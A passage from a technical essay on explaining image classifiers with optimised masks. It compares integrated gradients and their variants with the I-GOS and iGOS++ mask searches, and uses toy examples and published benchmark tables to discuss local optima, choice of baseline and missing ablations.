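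One weakness of the disc is its position in the centre of the image. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) argue in *SAM* that the disc biases the search strongly towards one type of explanation. A central position suits ImageNet, where the object is usually in the middle, but may not suit other collections. If the evidence is near an edge, the disc has to grow until it covers much of the picture. The class probability and its derivative are then both close to zero, so at first the size penalty largely determines how the mask shrinks.

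Agarwal and Nguyen also tried a greedy search that starts with nothing hidden. At each step it hides the two mask cells with the largest gradients, and it stops when the class probability falls to chance, which is 0.001 for 1,000 classes. Because it has no size penalty and takes a step whether or not the objective improves, it can cross a ridge, but it can still follow a misleading valley. In the example with the helpful background, it would hide the background first because the background has the largest gradient.

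Momentum can carry a search across a ridge if the search has already built up speed going downhill. It can't build up that speed from the unmasked start, because every gradient there points back towards 1. Adam also enlarges small gradients, so a weak slope still produces a step of normal size. But this helps only if the gradient points the right way, which the total gradient in the saturated example does not.

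Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, are more optimistic. They combine the deletion and preservation games in one objective and report that an optimiser with momentum, such as Adam, was "key for avoiding local optima". They give no figures for this, and their ablation study, on text, removes the added noise and individual terms of the objective but doesn't change the optimiser. Fong and Vedaldi's standard settings already include Adam, so momentum alone is unlikely to solve the problem completely.

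Fong and Vedaldi introduced jitter to prevent adversarial masks, and any help with local optima is a side effect. Averaging over shifts of up to 3 pixels smooths out dips in the objective that depend on the mask's exact position, and the randomness can move the search out of a shallow dip. Jitter doesn't prevent the stall at the unmasked image. A mask of all ones still hides nothing after a shift, so the score derivatives for a and b are still zero.

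Randomness that hides whole regions would work better. Suppose that every step temporarily hides each copy with probability 0.2, independently of the other. The score's derivative with respect to b is 1 whenever a is hidden and b is not, which happens 16% of the time. The average slope is therefore 0.16, more than the penalty's 0.1, and the search starts to move. (Integrated gradients also use derivatives from partly hidden images, but along a fixed path.)

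Brinner and Zarrieß use a similar method for text, setting 5% of the mask values to 0 or 1 at random in each step and adding Gaussian noise to the input. This raised agreement with human annotators slightly, from a token F1 of 0.454 to 0.473. Noise did not help with images, possibly because small random changes to individual pixels almost never hide an entire object.

### Runs from different starting masks

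Running the search on the same image from several starting masks is a direct test for local optima. Bansal and colleagues did this for the 2017 method on 1,735 ImageNet images, comparing the heatmap from one random start with those from four others. They measured similarity with SSIM, an index that equals 1 for identical pictures. They also tested robust versions of the two networks, given extra training to resist small adversarial changes.

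| Network | Average SSIM between starts | Deletion score: mean and typical spread | Insertion score: mean and typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.74 | 0.128 ± 0.028 | 0.535 ± 0.040 |
| ResNet50 | 0.72 | 0.206 ± 0.052 | 0.618 ± 0.056 |
| Robust GoogLeNet | 0.96 | 0.122 ± 0.009 | 0.400 ± 0.018 |
| Robust ResNet50 | 0.95 | 0.141 ± 0.012 | 0.433 ± 0.023 |

The spread is the standard deviation across starts for a single image, averaged over all images. On ResNet50, the deletion score of one image typically varied by a quarter of its mean when only the random seed changed. Equally good masks would probably not differ so much in their deletion scores, even if their heatmaps looked different.

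The penalties and the procedure were the same for the robust networks, but their heatmaps hardly depended on the starting mask. The instability must therefore come mainly from the classifier's score, as you would expect if the penalties are convex.

Averaging over a dataset hides most of this variation. Changing the number of iterations moved the average insertion score 74 times as much as changing the seed did. Comparisons of average scores between methods can therefore look stable even if the heatmaps for individual images are not.

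Some of the variation may arise because the search doesn't always settle, rather than because of local optima. Bansal and colleagues followed one photograph of a studio couch for 450 iterations. The mask converged after about 10 iterations on the robust ResNet50, but the objective kept fluctuating on the ordinary network. There, the mask looked stable at iteration 209, noisy at 289, 309 and 319, stable again at 379 and 409, and noisy at 449. A user who stops at iteration 300 could get a poor mask just because of when they stopped. However, this photograph was one of the two on which the ordinary and robust networks differed most, so it is an extreme case.

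Bansal and colleagues compare heatmaps and their scores, but not the final values of the objective, which would show whether one start had led to a worse solution than another. Qi and colleagues compare objective values between methods, but not between starts. On VGG19 with 28×28 masks, I-GOS reached a lower total objective value than the 2017 method at each of three settings of the penalty weights, by 0.07 to 0.11. So, on average, the 2017 search missed better masks. It may have got stuck, or some of its runs may not have converged when they ended.

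Li, who co-developed I-GOS, writes that direct optimisation "seems to suffer significantly from local optima". There appears to be no published count of how many images this affects.

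## Integrated gradients as an attribution method

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed integrated gradients to divide a network's score for one image among its pixels. This is a fixed calculation, like gradient times input, and needs no search. I-GOS instead uses integrated gradients to guide a search for a mask.

### Averaging the gradient along a line

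The method follows the straight line from the baseline image Ĩ to the image I and averages the gradient over all the images on it. Pixel i receives

IG_i = (I_i − Ĩ_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f_c(Ĩ + α(I − Ĩ))/∂I_i dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. If the baseline is black, the images on the line are darkened copies of the photograph. Each of them is also the masked image Φ(I, M) with every mask value set to α.

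In practice, a sum over m evenly spaced images replaces the integral:

IG_i ≈ (I_i − Ĩ_i) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂f_c(Ĩ + (k/m)(I − Ĩ))/∂I_i, for k = 1 to m

With m = 1 and a zero baseline, the sum is gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass.

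Their example of why averaging helps has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The gradient at the input is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. On the way from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and integrated gradients assign (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1.

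The same applies to the earlier image with two copies of an object. Its score was a + b − ab, and the derivatives for both copies were zero at the unmasked image. On the line from the baseline, a and b both equal α, so the derivative for each copy is 1 − α, which averages 0.5. Integrated gradients therefore give each copy half of the score and the background nothing.

### Completeness and the other axioms

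The attributions of all the pixels add up to f_c(I) − f_c(Ĩ), a property known as completeness. To see why, let h(α) be the score at position α on the line. By the chain rule,

h′(α) = Σ_i (I_i − Ĩ_i) · ∂f_c/∂I_i

with the derivatives taken at that position. Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the attributions, and integrating the left-hand side gives h(1) − h(0), the difference between the two scores. The kinks in ReLU networks do no harm, because such networks are differentiable almost everywhere.

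Completeness also lets a user check whether there are enough steps. In the one-variable example, if the gradient at the kink counts as 0, 20 steps give an attribution of 0.9 and 200 steps give 0.99. The correct total is 1, so 20 steps are too few.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a faulty network or an artefact of editing the image. Sensitivity, one of the two axioms they treat as fundamental, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails this in the one-variable example. Integrated gradients satisfy it because of completeness. The unchanged features have I_i − Ĩ_i = 0 and so receive zero attribution, which means the changed feature must account for the whole difference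 in score. A companion axiom requires zero attribution for any feature the function does not depend on.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their layers are built. For example, these two networks compute the same function:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass finite differences back through the layers instead of derivatives, give different answers for the two networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and SHAP, which is based on game theory, as also satisfying this axiom.

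Integrated gradients uses a straight line from the baseline to the image, but integrating gradients along any smooth path between them also satisfies completeness and implementation invariance. Among paths chosen independently of the function, only the straight line also guarantees symmetry for every function. Symmetry means that two inputs receive equal attributions if they play the same role in the function and their values equal each other in the image and in the baseline.

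Averaging over several paths can give different attributions. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attribute the whole output to x₁. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

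These properties don't guarantee a good heatmap. Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so a map that gave the whole score difference to one corner pixel would satisfy it. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, also question the symmetry argument for images, because the argument ignores where the pixels are. Sundararajan also co-wrote the earlier paper that made this argument.

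### Why the heatmaps are diffuse

The factor I_i − Ĩ_i means that a pixel's attribution depends on how much it differs from the baseline as well as on its average gradient. Suppose two pixels have the same average gradient of 0.01 and values of 0.9 and 0.1. With a black baseline (0), the brighter pixel's attribution is nine times the darker one's. With a white baseline (1), both attributions are negative, and the darker pixel's is nine times as large in magnitude. A blurred baseline favours edges and texture because blurring changes them most.

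According to Sundararajan and colleagues, a baseline must have a near-zero score and contain no signal of its own. A slightly altered photograph of a microscope can score zero for "elephant", but the heatmap would then partly reflect the microscope. They suggest using a black image or noise instead. However, a black image can suppress evidence that is itself dark, such as the black sheep, and Xu and colleagues point out that noise can create features that are not in the photograph, such as the spurious marks outside a starfish in one of their examples.

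In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of baseline matters by comparing heatmaps with human-annotated regions. They scored the heatmaps by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the black baseline with the average over two random ones raised the score from 0.655 to 0.689 on ImageNet but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.791 on retina scans.

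Even with a good baseline, the gradients along the line are noisy. In one photograph that Kapishnikov and colleagues examined, the score hardly changed over the last 70% of the line, yet the gradient stayed large. The network was still sensitive to individual pixels, but mostly in directions that the line does not follow. Completeness does not keep this noise out of the map, because it constrains only the sum of the attributions. If two background pixels each differ from the baseline by 0.1 and have average gradients of 4 and −4, their attributions are 0.4 and −0.4. These cancel in the total, but both pixels stand out in the heatmap. The noise only partly averages out along the line, because gradients at different points on it tend to be correlated.

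### Changing the path

Blur IG, the method of Xu and colleagues, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpens it gradually. At each step, it multiplies the gradient by the change that sharpening makes to the pixel, rather than by the pixel's difference from a separate baseline. Gaussian blur has the advantage of removing structure without adding any.

The path also shows at what level of detail the network recognises something. In their examples, most of the score for a steel arch bridge built up while the blur fell from a standard deviation of 6 pixels to 3, and most of the score for a Maltese dog built up below 3 pixels. However, sharpening changes pixels most at edges, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* that Blur IG tends to trace the object's outline.

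Guided IG, from Kapishnikov and colleagues, builds its path step by step. Of the pixels that have not yet reached their final value, each step selects the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients and moves only those towards their values in the image. A pixel's attribution is its gradient times the distance it moves, so pixels that move while their gradients are small accumulate little noise. The path can deviate far from the straight line, but a user can limit this by choosing anchors, which are points on the line that the path must pass through. The steps for one image have to run in sequence because each depends on the gradients from the previous step.

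The table gives agreement with human annotations, using a black baseline where a method needs one. The edge detector ignores the network entirely.

| Method | ImageNet | Open Images | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
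| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |

Integrated gradients barely beat the edge detector on ImageNet and lose to it on Open Images, another collection of photographs. Kapishnikov and colleagues also ran a test without human annotations, in which they revealed the highlighted regions to the network and measured its confidence. On the same ImageNet network, integrated gradients scored 0.499 and the edge detector 0.371, so the maps contain information about the network. Guided IG does better than integrated gradients on both tests for photographs, but on the 165 retina scans it does worse than the edge detector unless it has anchors.

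Spectral integrated gradients, a method from Kim and colleagues, adds the image's broad structure before its fine detail. It splits the difference I − Ĩ into components with a singular value decomposition and adds those that account for the most difference first. The method takes about 16% longer than ordinary integrated gradients. It had the highest insertion score of ten methods on all three ImageNet networks, but not on every network for flower photographs. Kim and colleagues prove that their path is optimal in that it reconstructs as much of the difference as possible from a limited number of components. They stress that this does not guarantee attributions that are faithful to the network, and that the straight-line path does not guarantee this either.

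### Reweighting the gradients

Other variants keep the path but weight the gradients along it differently. *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (2025) multiplies the gradient at position α by a chosen weight g(α). *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the attributions over many baselines sampled on the line, and proves that this is a special case of the same weighting. The gradient at α is used only for baselines that lie before α, so its weight is the probability of drawing such a baseline.

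If the baselines are drawn evenly, the weight is α, which favours gradients near the image. These are the wrong gradients to favour when the score is saturated there, because they are close to zero. In the one-variable example, the attribution falls from 1 to 0.25, and completeness no longer holds.

IDGI, which Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, introduced, filters each step along the path. It splits the step into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part does not change the score to first order, so Yang and colleagues regard its attributions as noise and drop them. If a step changes the score by d and the gradient there is g, pixel i receives

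d · g_i² / Σ_j g_j²

This preserves completeness, but the formula no longer includes how far the pixel moves. For the earlier linear classifier, with weights of 2 and 1, pixel values of 0 and 5, and a zero baseline, integrated gradients assign 0 and 5, which is exactly what each pixel contributes. IDGI assigns 4 and 1, so most of the credit goes to a pixel that never changed. The attributions of −4 and 4 that IDGI removed as noise were needed to get the correct result.

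IDGI nevertheless raised the insertion score for all three paths that Yang and colleagues tried, on all 11 networks. On ResNet50V2, for example, the straight line's score rose from 0.338 to 0.431. Agreement with annotated object regions also improved. But Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared six methods and found that IDGI had the worst overlap with object outlines on all six ImageNet networks they tested. Both results can be right, because Yang and colleagues used the best threshold for each map or a measure that needs no threshold, while Myana and colleagues averaged over 19 fixed thresholds. Squaring the gradients concentrates the map on a few pixels, so very little of the object would remain at most fixed thresholds.

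Myana and colleagues propose ERIG, which divides the score change at each step among the pixels in proportion to exp(g_i²/τ). A large temperature τ spreads the credit almost evenly, and a small one concentrates it on the pixels with the largest gradients. Across networks and three tests based on adding or removing pixels, ERIG outperformed the strongest competing methods by only 0.44% on average. Its overlap with object outlines was clearly better, at 0.162 on ResNet101 compared with 0.078 for integrated gradients.

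ERIG's headline result is that its maps change about 55 times less than the next-best method's when the image changes slightly. Much of that advantage comes from measures that do not adjust for the size of the attributions, which are tiny if the credit is spread over all the pixels. On the measure that does adjust for size, the advantage is between 1.4 and 13 times. A uniform map would be perfectly stable but useless, and Myana and colleagues warn that stability does not guarantee a faithful explanation. Because exp(0) is 1, ERIG also gives some credit to pixels that the network ignores, breaking the axiom that such pixels receive zero.

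No path has consistently scored best. Yang and colleagues found that Blur IG had a lower insertion score than ordinary integrated gradients on all 11 of their networks. Kim and colleagues found that it had a higher score on all three of their ImageNet networks, including VGG16 and InceptionV3, which both studies tested. Myana and colleagues found it higher on three networks and lower on three. Differences in how the studies ran the insertion test may explain part of the conflict. Yang and colleagues, for instance, inserted pixels into a black image in steps of 5%. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want researchers to report the choices behind every published heatmap, including the baseline and the path.

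## Integrated gradients as a search direction: I-GOS

I-GOS (Integrated-Gradients Optimized Saliency), by Qi and colleagues, keeps the deletion game and its penalties but replaces the gradient of the class score with the average of that gradient along the line from the current mask to a mask that hides everything.

### Moving towards a known low score

Mask search differs from most non-convex problems because we know in advance what nearly minimises one part of its objective, the class score f_c(Φ(I, M)). A mask of all zeros (M = 0) turns the photograph into the baseline image, whose class score is about as low as the network can produce. This mask is useless as an explanation because it hides the whole picture, and it incurs the largest possible size penalty.

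Qi and colleagues treat the penalties as limits on how much a mask may hide and how much it may vary between neighbouring cells. The all-zero mask lies outside these limits. Their two-dimensional illustration shows a starting point, a local optimum and the baseline. In it, ordinary gradient descent follows the local slope into the local optimum, while a search that keeps heading for the baseline reaches a better point before it leaves the permitted region. They "speculate" that this works better than gradient descent, but a two-dimensional drawing can't show what happens with hundreds or thousands of mask values.

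I-GOS only collects gradients along the straight line from the mask to zero, and these gradients differ from cell to cell. Moving the mask itself along that line would fade the whole picture evenly and give every pixel the same importance.

### Deriving the direction

Take the current mask M and multiply it by s/S, where S is the number of points on the line and s runs from 1 to S. The masked image at point s is

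Φ(I, (s/S)·M) = Ĩ + (s/S)·M⊙(I − Ĩ)

If M_i rises slightly, pixel i of this image changes at the rate (s/S)·(I_i − Ĩ_i). By the chain rule, the average derivative of the score with respect to M_i is therefore

D_i(M) = (I_i − Ĩ_i) · (1/S) Σ_s (s/S) · ∂f_c/∂I_i

with each ∂f_c/∂I_i taken at the masked image for that s. Qi and colleagues usually set S to 20. A cell of a coarse mask collects the derivatives from all the pixels it affects.

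The factor I_i − Ĩ_i also appears in the ordinary mask gradient. The factor s/S is there because changing M has less effect on a faded copy of the mask. With 20 copies, the weights range from 0.05 for the faintest to 1 for the current mask. With many steps and M = 1, D is the same weighted version of integrated gradients that *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* derives. D therefore lacks completeness, but a search direction doesn't need to divide up the score exactly.

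A different sum is more informative here. Let h(w) be the class score when the mask is w·M. With many steps, integration by parts gives

Σ_i M_i·D_i = ∫₀¹ w·h′(w) dw = h(1) − ∫₀¹ h(w) dw

The right-hand side is the score at the current mask minus the average score on the line from that mask to the baseline. If this difference is positive, a step against D has a component towards the all-zero mask, which is what "towards the baseline" means precisely.

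The formula also shows when integrated gradients help with saturation. In the earlier example of a saturated score, the ordinary derivative was far too small to overcome the size penalty of 0.1. The probability there rises from almost 0 to almost 1 around the middle of the line, so its average and D are both about 0.5, and I-GOS would start to hide the object immediately. But if a network still recognised the object at 5% contrast, the average score would be about 0.95 and D would be about 0.05, too small to overcome the penalty.

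### One run of I-GOS

1. Blur the image heavily to make the baseline, and set every mask value to 1. Li reports that the group checks that the network's confidence on the blurred image is close to 0.
2. Multiply the mask by 1/20, 2/20 and so on up to 1, enlarge the copies to the size of the image, and form 20 masked images. Add different random noise to the photograph for each one, to discourage adversarial masks.
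3. Run the network forwards and backwards on all 20 images and average the derivatives with respect to the mask. This gives D.
4. Add the ordinary gradient of the size penalty and total variation, which gives the total gradient TG.
5. Choose a step size α by backtracking line search.
6. Replace M with M − α·TG, and clip any value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6, usually 10 to 20 times, and display 1 − M.

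The penalties are convex, so they keep their ordinary gradients. They also help reduce the diffuseness of integrated gradients. A cell whose average derivative is smaller than its size penalty moves back towards 1, unless the total variation penalty keeps it low. Qi and colleagues expect this to gradually remove the irrelevant parts of the map.

Computing D takes 20 backward passes, so it makes sense to get as much as possible out of each one. Backtracking line search does this by trying a long step first and shortening it until the objective falls enough. The usual test is the Armijo condition. For an objective F and a step of size α in direction d, it requires

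F(M + α·d) − F(M) ≤ α·β·∇F(M)·d

where β is a constant between 0 and 1. The product α·∇F(M)·d is the change that the linear approximation predicts, so the objective must fall by at least a fraction β of the predicted amount.

I-GOS moves in the direction d = −TG. Because TG contains averaged gradients, ∇F(M)·d may be positive, in which case the condition would accept steps that make the objective worse. Qi and colleagues therefore replace ∇F with TG on the right-hand side:

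F(M − α·TG) − F(M) ≤ −α·β·‖TG‖²

They set β to 0.0001, so almost any real decrease passes. They also allow a very long first trial step.

If d points downhill on F, a short enough step always passes the ordinary Armijo test. The revised test doesn't guarantee this, because −TG may point uphill on F. Qi and colleagues therefore set a minimum step size. If the trial step shrinks to that minimum, I-GOS takes it even if the objective rises.

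### The two copies again

In the earlier example with two copies of the object and a background, the score was a + b − ab, and gradient descent could not leave the unmasked image. At a mask scaled by w, the score's derivative for each copy is 1 − w, and the chain rule adds a factor of w. Over the 20 values from 0.05 to 1, the average of w is 0.525 and the average of w² is 0.35875, which gives

D_a = D_b = 0.525 − 0.35875 = 0.16625

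This exceeds the penalty of λ = 0.1, so the total derivative for each copy is 0.06625 and I-GOS starts to hide both. The background has a score derivative of 0, so the penalty keeps it fully visible.

The first step must also be long enough to cross the ridge next to the starting mask. To pass the line-search test, α must be greater than about 3.02. If the longest allowed step is 10, the first step hides 66% of each copy and lowers the objective from 1.0 to 0.69. At the new mask, the average derivative has risen to 0.40, and the second step hides both copies completely, lowering the objective to 0.2, its lowest possible value.

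If the longest allowed step were 1, no trial step would pass, and I-GOS would take the minimum step uphill. Ordinary gradient descent fails here with any step length.

I-GOS also avoids the misleading valley in the version where the background helps the classifier a little and gradient descent hides only the background. The averaged derivative is 0.088 for the background and 0.150 for each copy. Only the copies' derivatives exceed the penalty of 0.1, so I-GOS can hide the copies, leave the background visible and reach 0.2.

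But the method works only if the penalty is small enough. In the original version of the example, λ = 0.3 exceeds 0.16625, so the search stays at the unmasked image, even though hiding both copies would lower the objective from 1.0 to 0.6.

These numbers include the factor s/S, which comes from differentiating with respect to M. Without it, the average derivative for each copy would be 0.475, and the search would move even with λ = 0.3.

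### What happens with a quadratic score

Qi and colleagues prove that the averaged gradient of a quadratic function is just a rescaled ordinary gradient if the baseline is the function's optimum. The gradient of a quadratic changes at a constant rate along a straight line. At a fraction w of the way from the baseline to the current point, it is

w·g_M + (1 − w)·g_0

where g_M is the gradient at the current point and g_0 the gradient at the baseline. With S points, the average is

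((S + 1)/(2S))·g_M + ((S − 1)/(2S))·g_0

At an optimum, g_0 is zero, which leaves 0.525·g_M for S = 20. The direction is then the same as in ordinary gradient descent, and the revised Armijo condition is the ordinary one up to a constant.

Their proof averages the gradients without the factor s/S. With the factor and S = 20, the average is 0.35875·g_M + 0.16625·g_0. This is again a rescaled ordinary gradient if g_0 is zero, so the conclusion still holds.

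The result is reassuring because it shows that I-GOS does nothing strange on a simple function. It also means that integrated gradients can't improve the search direction there. Any benefit requires a non-quadratic score or a baseline where the gradient is not zero.

The two-copy score is an example of the second case. It is quadratic, and the all-zero mask gives the lowest score only because mask values cannot go below 0. The gradient at that mask is 1 for each copy and 0 for the background. At the unmasked image, g_M is zero, so the direction comes entirely from 0.16625·g_0.

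The gradient at the all-zero mask measures how much the score rises when a little of one region appears in an otherwise hidden picture. This helps when the evidence is redundant, because each copy affects the score when the other is hidden. Fong and Vedaldi start their search with a disc that hides the object, which provides similar information.

### Gradient descent on a different objective

When they introduced I-GOS, Qi and colleagues wrote that it was no longer a conventional optimisation problem, because it mixes two types of gradient. Khorram, Lawson and Li (2021), in *iGOS++*, which extends the method, offer a simpler interpretation. I-GOS is equivalent to gradient descent on

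minimise (1/S) Σ_s f_c(Φ(I, (s/S)·M)) + g(M)

where g(M) stands for the size penalty and total variation. Differentiating the first term gives exactly D, including the factor s/S. Khorram and colleagues say that this makes I-GOS "a proper optimization algorithm".

Li describes this objective as fading the image instead of the mask. Blending the photograph with the baseline in the proportion w to 1 − w and then applying M gives Ĩ + w·M⊙(I − Ĩ), the same result as applying the mask w·M to the original photograph. I-GOS therefore searches for a mask that lowers the class score on the photograph and on 19 fainter versions of it.

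In the two-copy example with λ = 0.1, this averaged objective falls all the way along the path where both copies fade together, from 0.69 at the unmasked image to 0.2 with both copies hidden. With λ = 0.3, the objective is still lower with both copies hidden, at 0.60 compared with 0.69, but a ridge about 0.05 high separates the two masks. So averaging can remove a local optimum, but it doesn't make the problem convex.

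The averaged objective can also have a different best mask from the original, so even a perfect search of it can return the wrong answer to the original problem. With λ = 0.4, the original objective is 1.0 for the unmasked image and 0.8 with both copies hidden, so hiding them is better. The averaged objective is 0.69 for the unmasked image and 0.8 with both hidden, so its best mask hides nothing.

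Averaging can make the result worse even when ordinary gradient descent has no difficulty. Suppose a region adds 0.15 to the score independently of everything else, and hiding it adds 0.1 to the size penalty. Ordinary gradient descent correctly hides it. I-GOS leaves it visible because the averaged derivative is 0.525 × 0.15 ≈ 0.079, which is less than 0.1. When evidence adds up like this, averaging has the same effect as making the size penalty about 1.9 times larger, so the same λ can produce a different trade-off in the two methods.

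The original line search also doesn't match the search direction. The direction TG lowers the averaged objective, but the line search tests whether the original objective falls. In iGOS++, Khorram and colleagues changed the test to compare objective values summed over the 20 scaled masks, so every trial step needs 20 evaluations for each part of the score. They name the step-size calculation as the main reason iGOS++ takes 12 to 17 seconds per image on ResNet50, compared with about 1.5 seconds for I-GOS.

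### Lower objectives in less time

The most relevant evidence that I-GOS finds better masks is the comparison of objective values on VGG19 with 28×28 masks. Qi and colleagues report these average totals at three settings of the penalty weights:

| Setting | 2017 method | I-GOS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3349 | 0.2241 | 33% |
| Second | 0.4857 | 0.3739 | 23% |
| Third | 0.6794 | 0.6098 | 10% |

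These totals measure how well each method optimised its objective, whereas insertion and deletion scores can favour a mask for reasons unrelated to the search. f_c appears to be a probability here, since raw scores would normally be larger than these values. If so, a gap of 0.11 would be equivalent to 11 percentage points of class probability.

The averages do not show whether I-GOS improved most masks slightly or greatly improved a few very poor ones. Only the second pattern would suggest that it escaped occasional bad local optima.

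I-GOS was also faster than the 2017 method. Qi and colleagues timed both on ResNet50 with one Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card, averaging over 5,000 images. Across five mask resolutions, I-GOS took 5.6 to 6.1 seconds per image, and the 2017 method took 14.2 to 17.0 seconds. I-GOS needed about 13 iterations of 20 gradients each, or 260 gradients in total, while the 2017 method could run for up to 500 iterations of one gradient each. Fong and Vedaldi themselves used 300 iterations, which would take roughly 9 to 10 seconds if the time grows in proportion to the number of iterations.

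The speed advantage is weak evidence about the search direction. Khorram and colleagues later cut the time for I-GOS to about 1.5 seconds by improving the code, a larger speedup than I-GOS originally had over the 2017 method. Their times for the 2017 method are identical to the earlier ones, so they probably did not rerun it with similar improvements.

### The missing comparison

Qi and colleagues attribute the better masks to integrated gradients, but I-GOS differs from Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method in several other ways. I-GOS chooses its step size by line search, while the 2017 method's standard settings use Adam with a fixed learning rate. I-GOS also adds noise to the image 20 times per iteration. As published, the two methods start from different masks, and only the 2017 method shifts the image at random.

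Isolating the effect of integrated gradients would require running I-GOS with ordinary gradients and leaving everything else unchanged. In their ablation study, Qi and colleagues remove total variation, the noise and the line search one at a time, but always keep the integrated gradients.

The ablation still provides some indirect evidence. Replacing the line search with a fixed step size of 1 hardly changed the deletion score at 28×28 on VGG19, from 0.0899 to 0.0906, which is still clearly better than the 2017 method's 0.1056. The insertion score fell from 0.5701 to 0.5403, close to the 2017 method's 0.5335. So the line search could explain most of the advantage in insertion at this resolution, but not the advantage in deletion.

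Noise made little difference at 28×28, so it probably doesn't explain the deletion result either. Integrated gradients could plausibly be the cause, but so could the starting mask, the random shifts or Adam. The case for integrated gradients is much weaker at 224×224, because I-GOS without noise had a worse deletion score than the 2017 method and almost the same insertion score.

In later work by the same group, Khorram and colleagues ablate iGOS++ by changing the objective, the noise, the step size and the smoothness penalty, but again include no run with ordinary gradients. They also compare the final objective values of iGOS++ and a simpler extension of I-GOS, but both methods use integrated gradients.

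*Diverse Explanations for Object Detectors with Nesterov-Accelerated iGOS++*, by Jiang, Khorram and Li, kept the integrated gradients and changed the rule for taking a step. It applied iGOS++ to Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and classifies several objects in a picture, and compared line search with three optimisers that use momentum: Nesterov accelerated gradient (NAG), Adam, and Nadam, which combines the first two.

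| Step rule | Deletion, 16×16 | Insertion, 16×16 | Deletion, 100×100 | Insertion, 100×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line search | 0.5630 | 0.6692 | 0.2370 | 0.5455 |
| NAG | 0.5577 | 0.6760 | 0.2380 | 0.5478 |
| Adam | 0.5747 | 0.6439 | 0.2997 | 0.4329 |
| Nadam | 0.6272 | 0.5895 | 0.4621 | 0.2951 |

At a resolution of 100×100, replacing line search with Adam lowered the insertion score by 0.11, even though both versions used integrated gradients as the search direction. Jiang and colleagues observed that Adam and Nadam tended to leave scattered noisy pixels in the heatmaps. Since the 2017 method normally uses Adam, the optimiser may be part of the reason it does worse than I-GOS, especially at high resolution.

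However, these runs had at most five iterations and explained an object detector, so the size of the effect may not carry over to image classification. The 2017 method runs Adam for far more iterations, so it has more time to converge.

The missing comparison would be easy to run with the group's published code, *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)* by Lawson, Khorram and Jiang. The instructions list a choice between line search and NAG but no option for ordinary gradients. However, users can set the number of integration steps. By the published formula, a single step uses only the current mask, so D becomes the ordinary gradient and the revised Armijo condition becomes the ordinary one.

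I-GOS averages over 20 noise samples, so setting S to 1 would also reduce the number of noise samples to one. A fairer control would average 20 noisy gradients computed at the current mask. The two searches would then use the same number of noise samples and about the same computing time, and would differ only in whether they compute gradients along the line to the baseline or at the current mask.

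Such a test should also use more than one starting mask. Ordinary gradients may be close to zero at the unmasked image, as in the two-copy example, so a comparison from that start alone would favour I-GOS. If its advantage disappeared when both searches started from a disc, the main benefit of integrated gradients would be to help the search leave the unmasked image. The final values of the original objective for each image would show how often either search had stopped at a worse mask. No published study appears to have run such a test.

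### Where I-GOS still fails

Qi and colleagues cannot prove that I-GOS converges, and they note that some runs still stop at a local optimum. They have never seen it diverge, but this is weak evidence of convergence because clipping keeps every mask value between 0 and 1. Gradient descent on the averaged objective is not guaranteed to reach the best mask either. Jiang and colleagues write only that integrated gradients "sometimes" steer the search away from local optima.

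Li and his group found the minimal sets of cells mentioned earlier by beam search, which keeps several promising sets and extends them step by step. Beam search did better than I-GOS on those 7×7 grids, and Li attributes this to the problem being non-convex. But the beam search was for sufficient evidence, whereas I-GOS searches for necessary evidence, so some of the difference may come from the goal rather than the search method.

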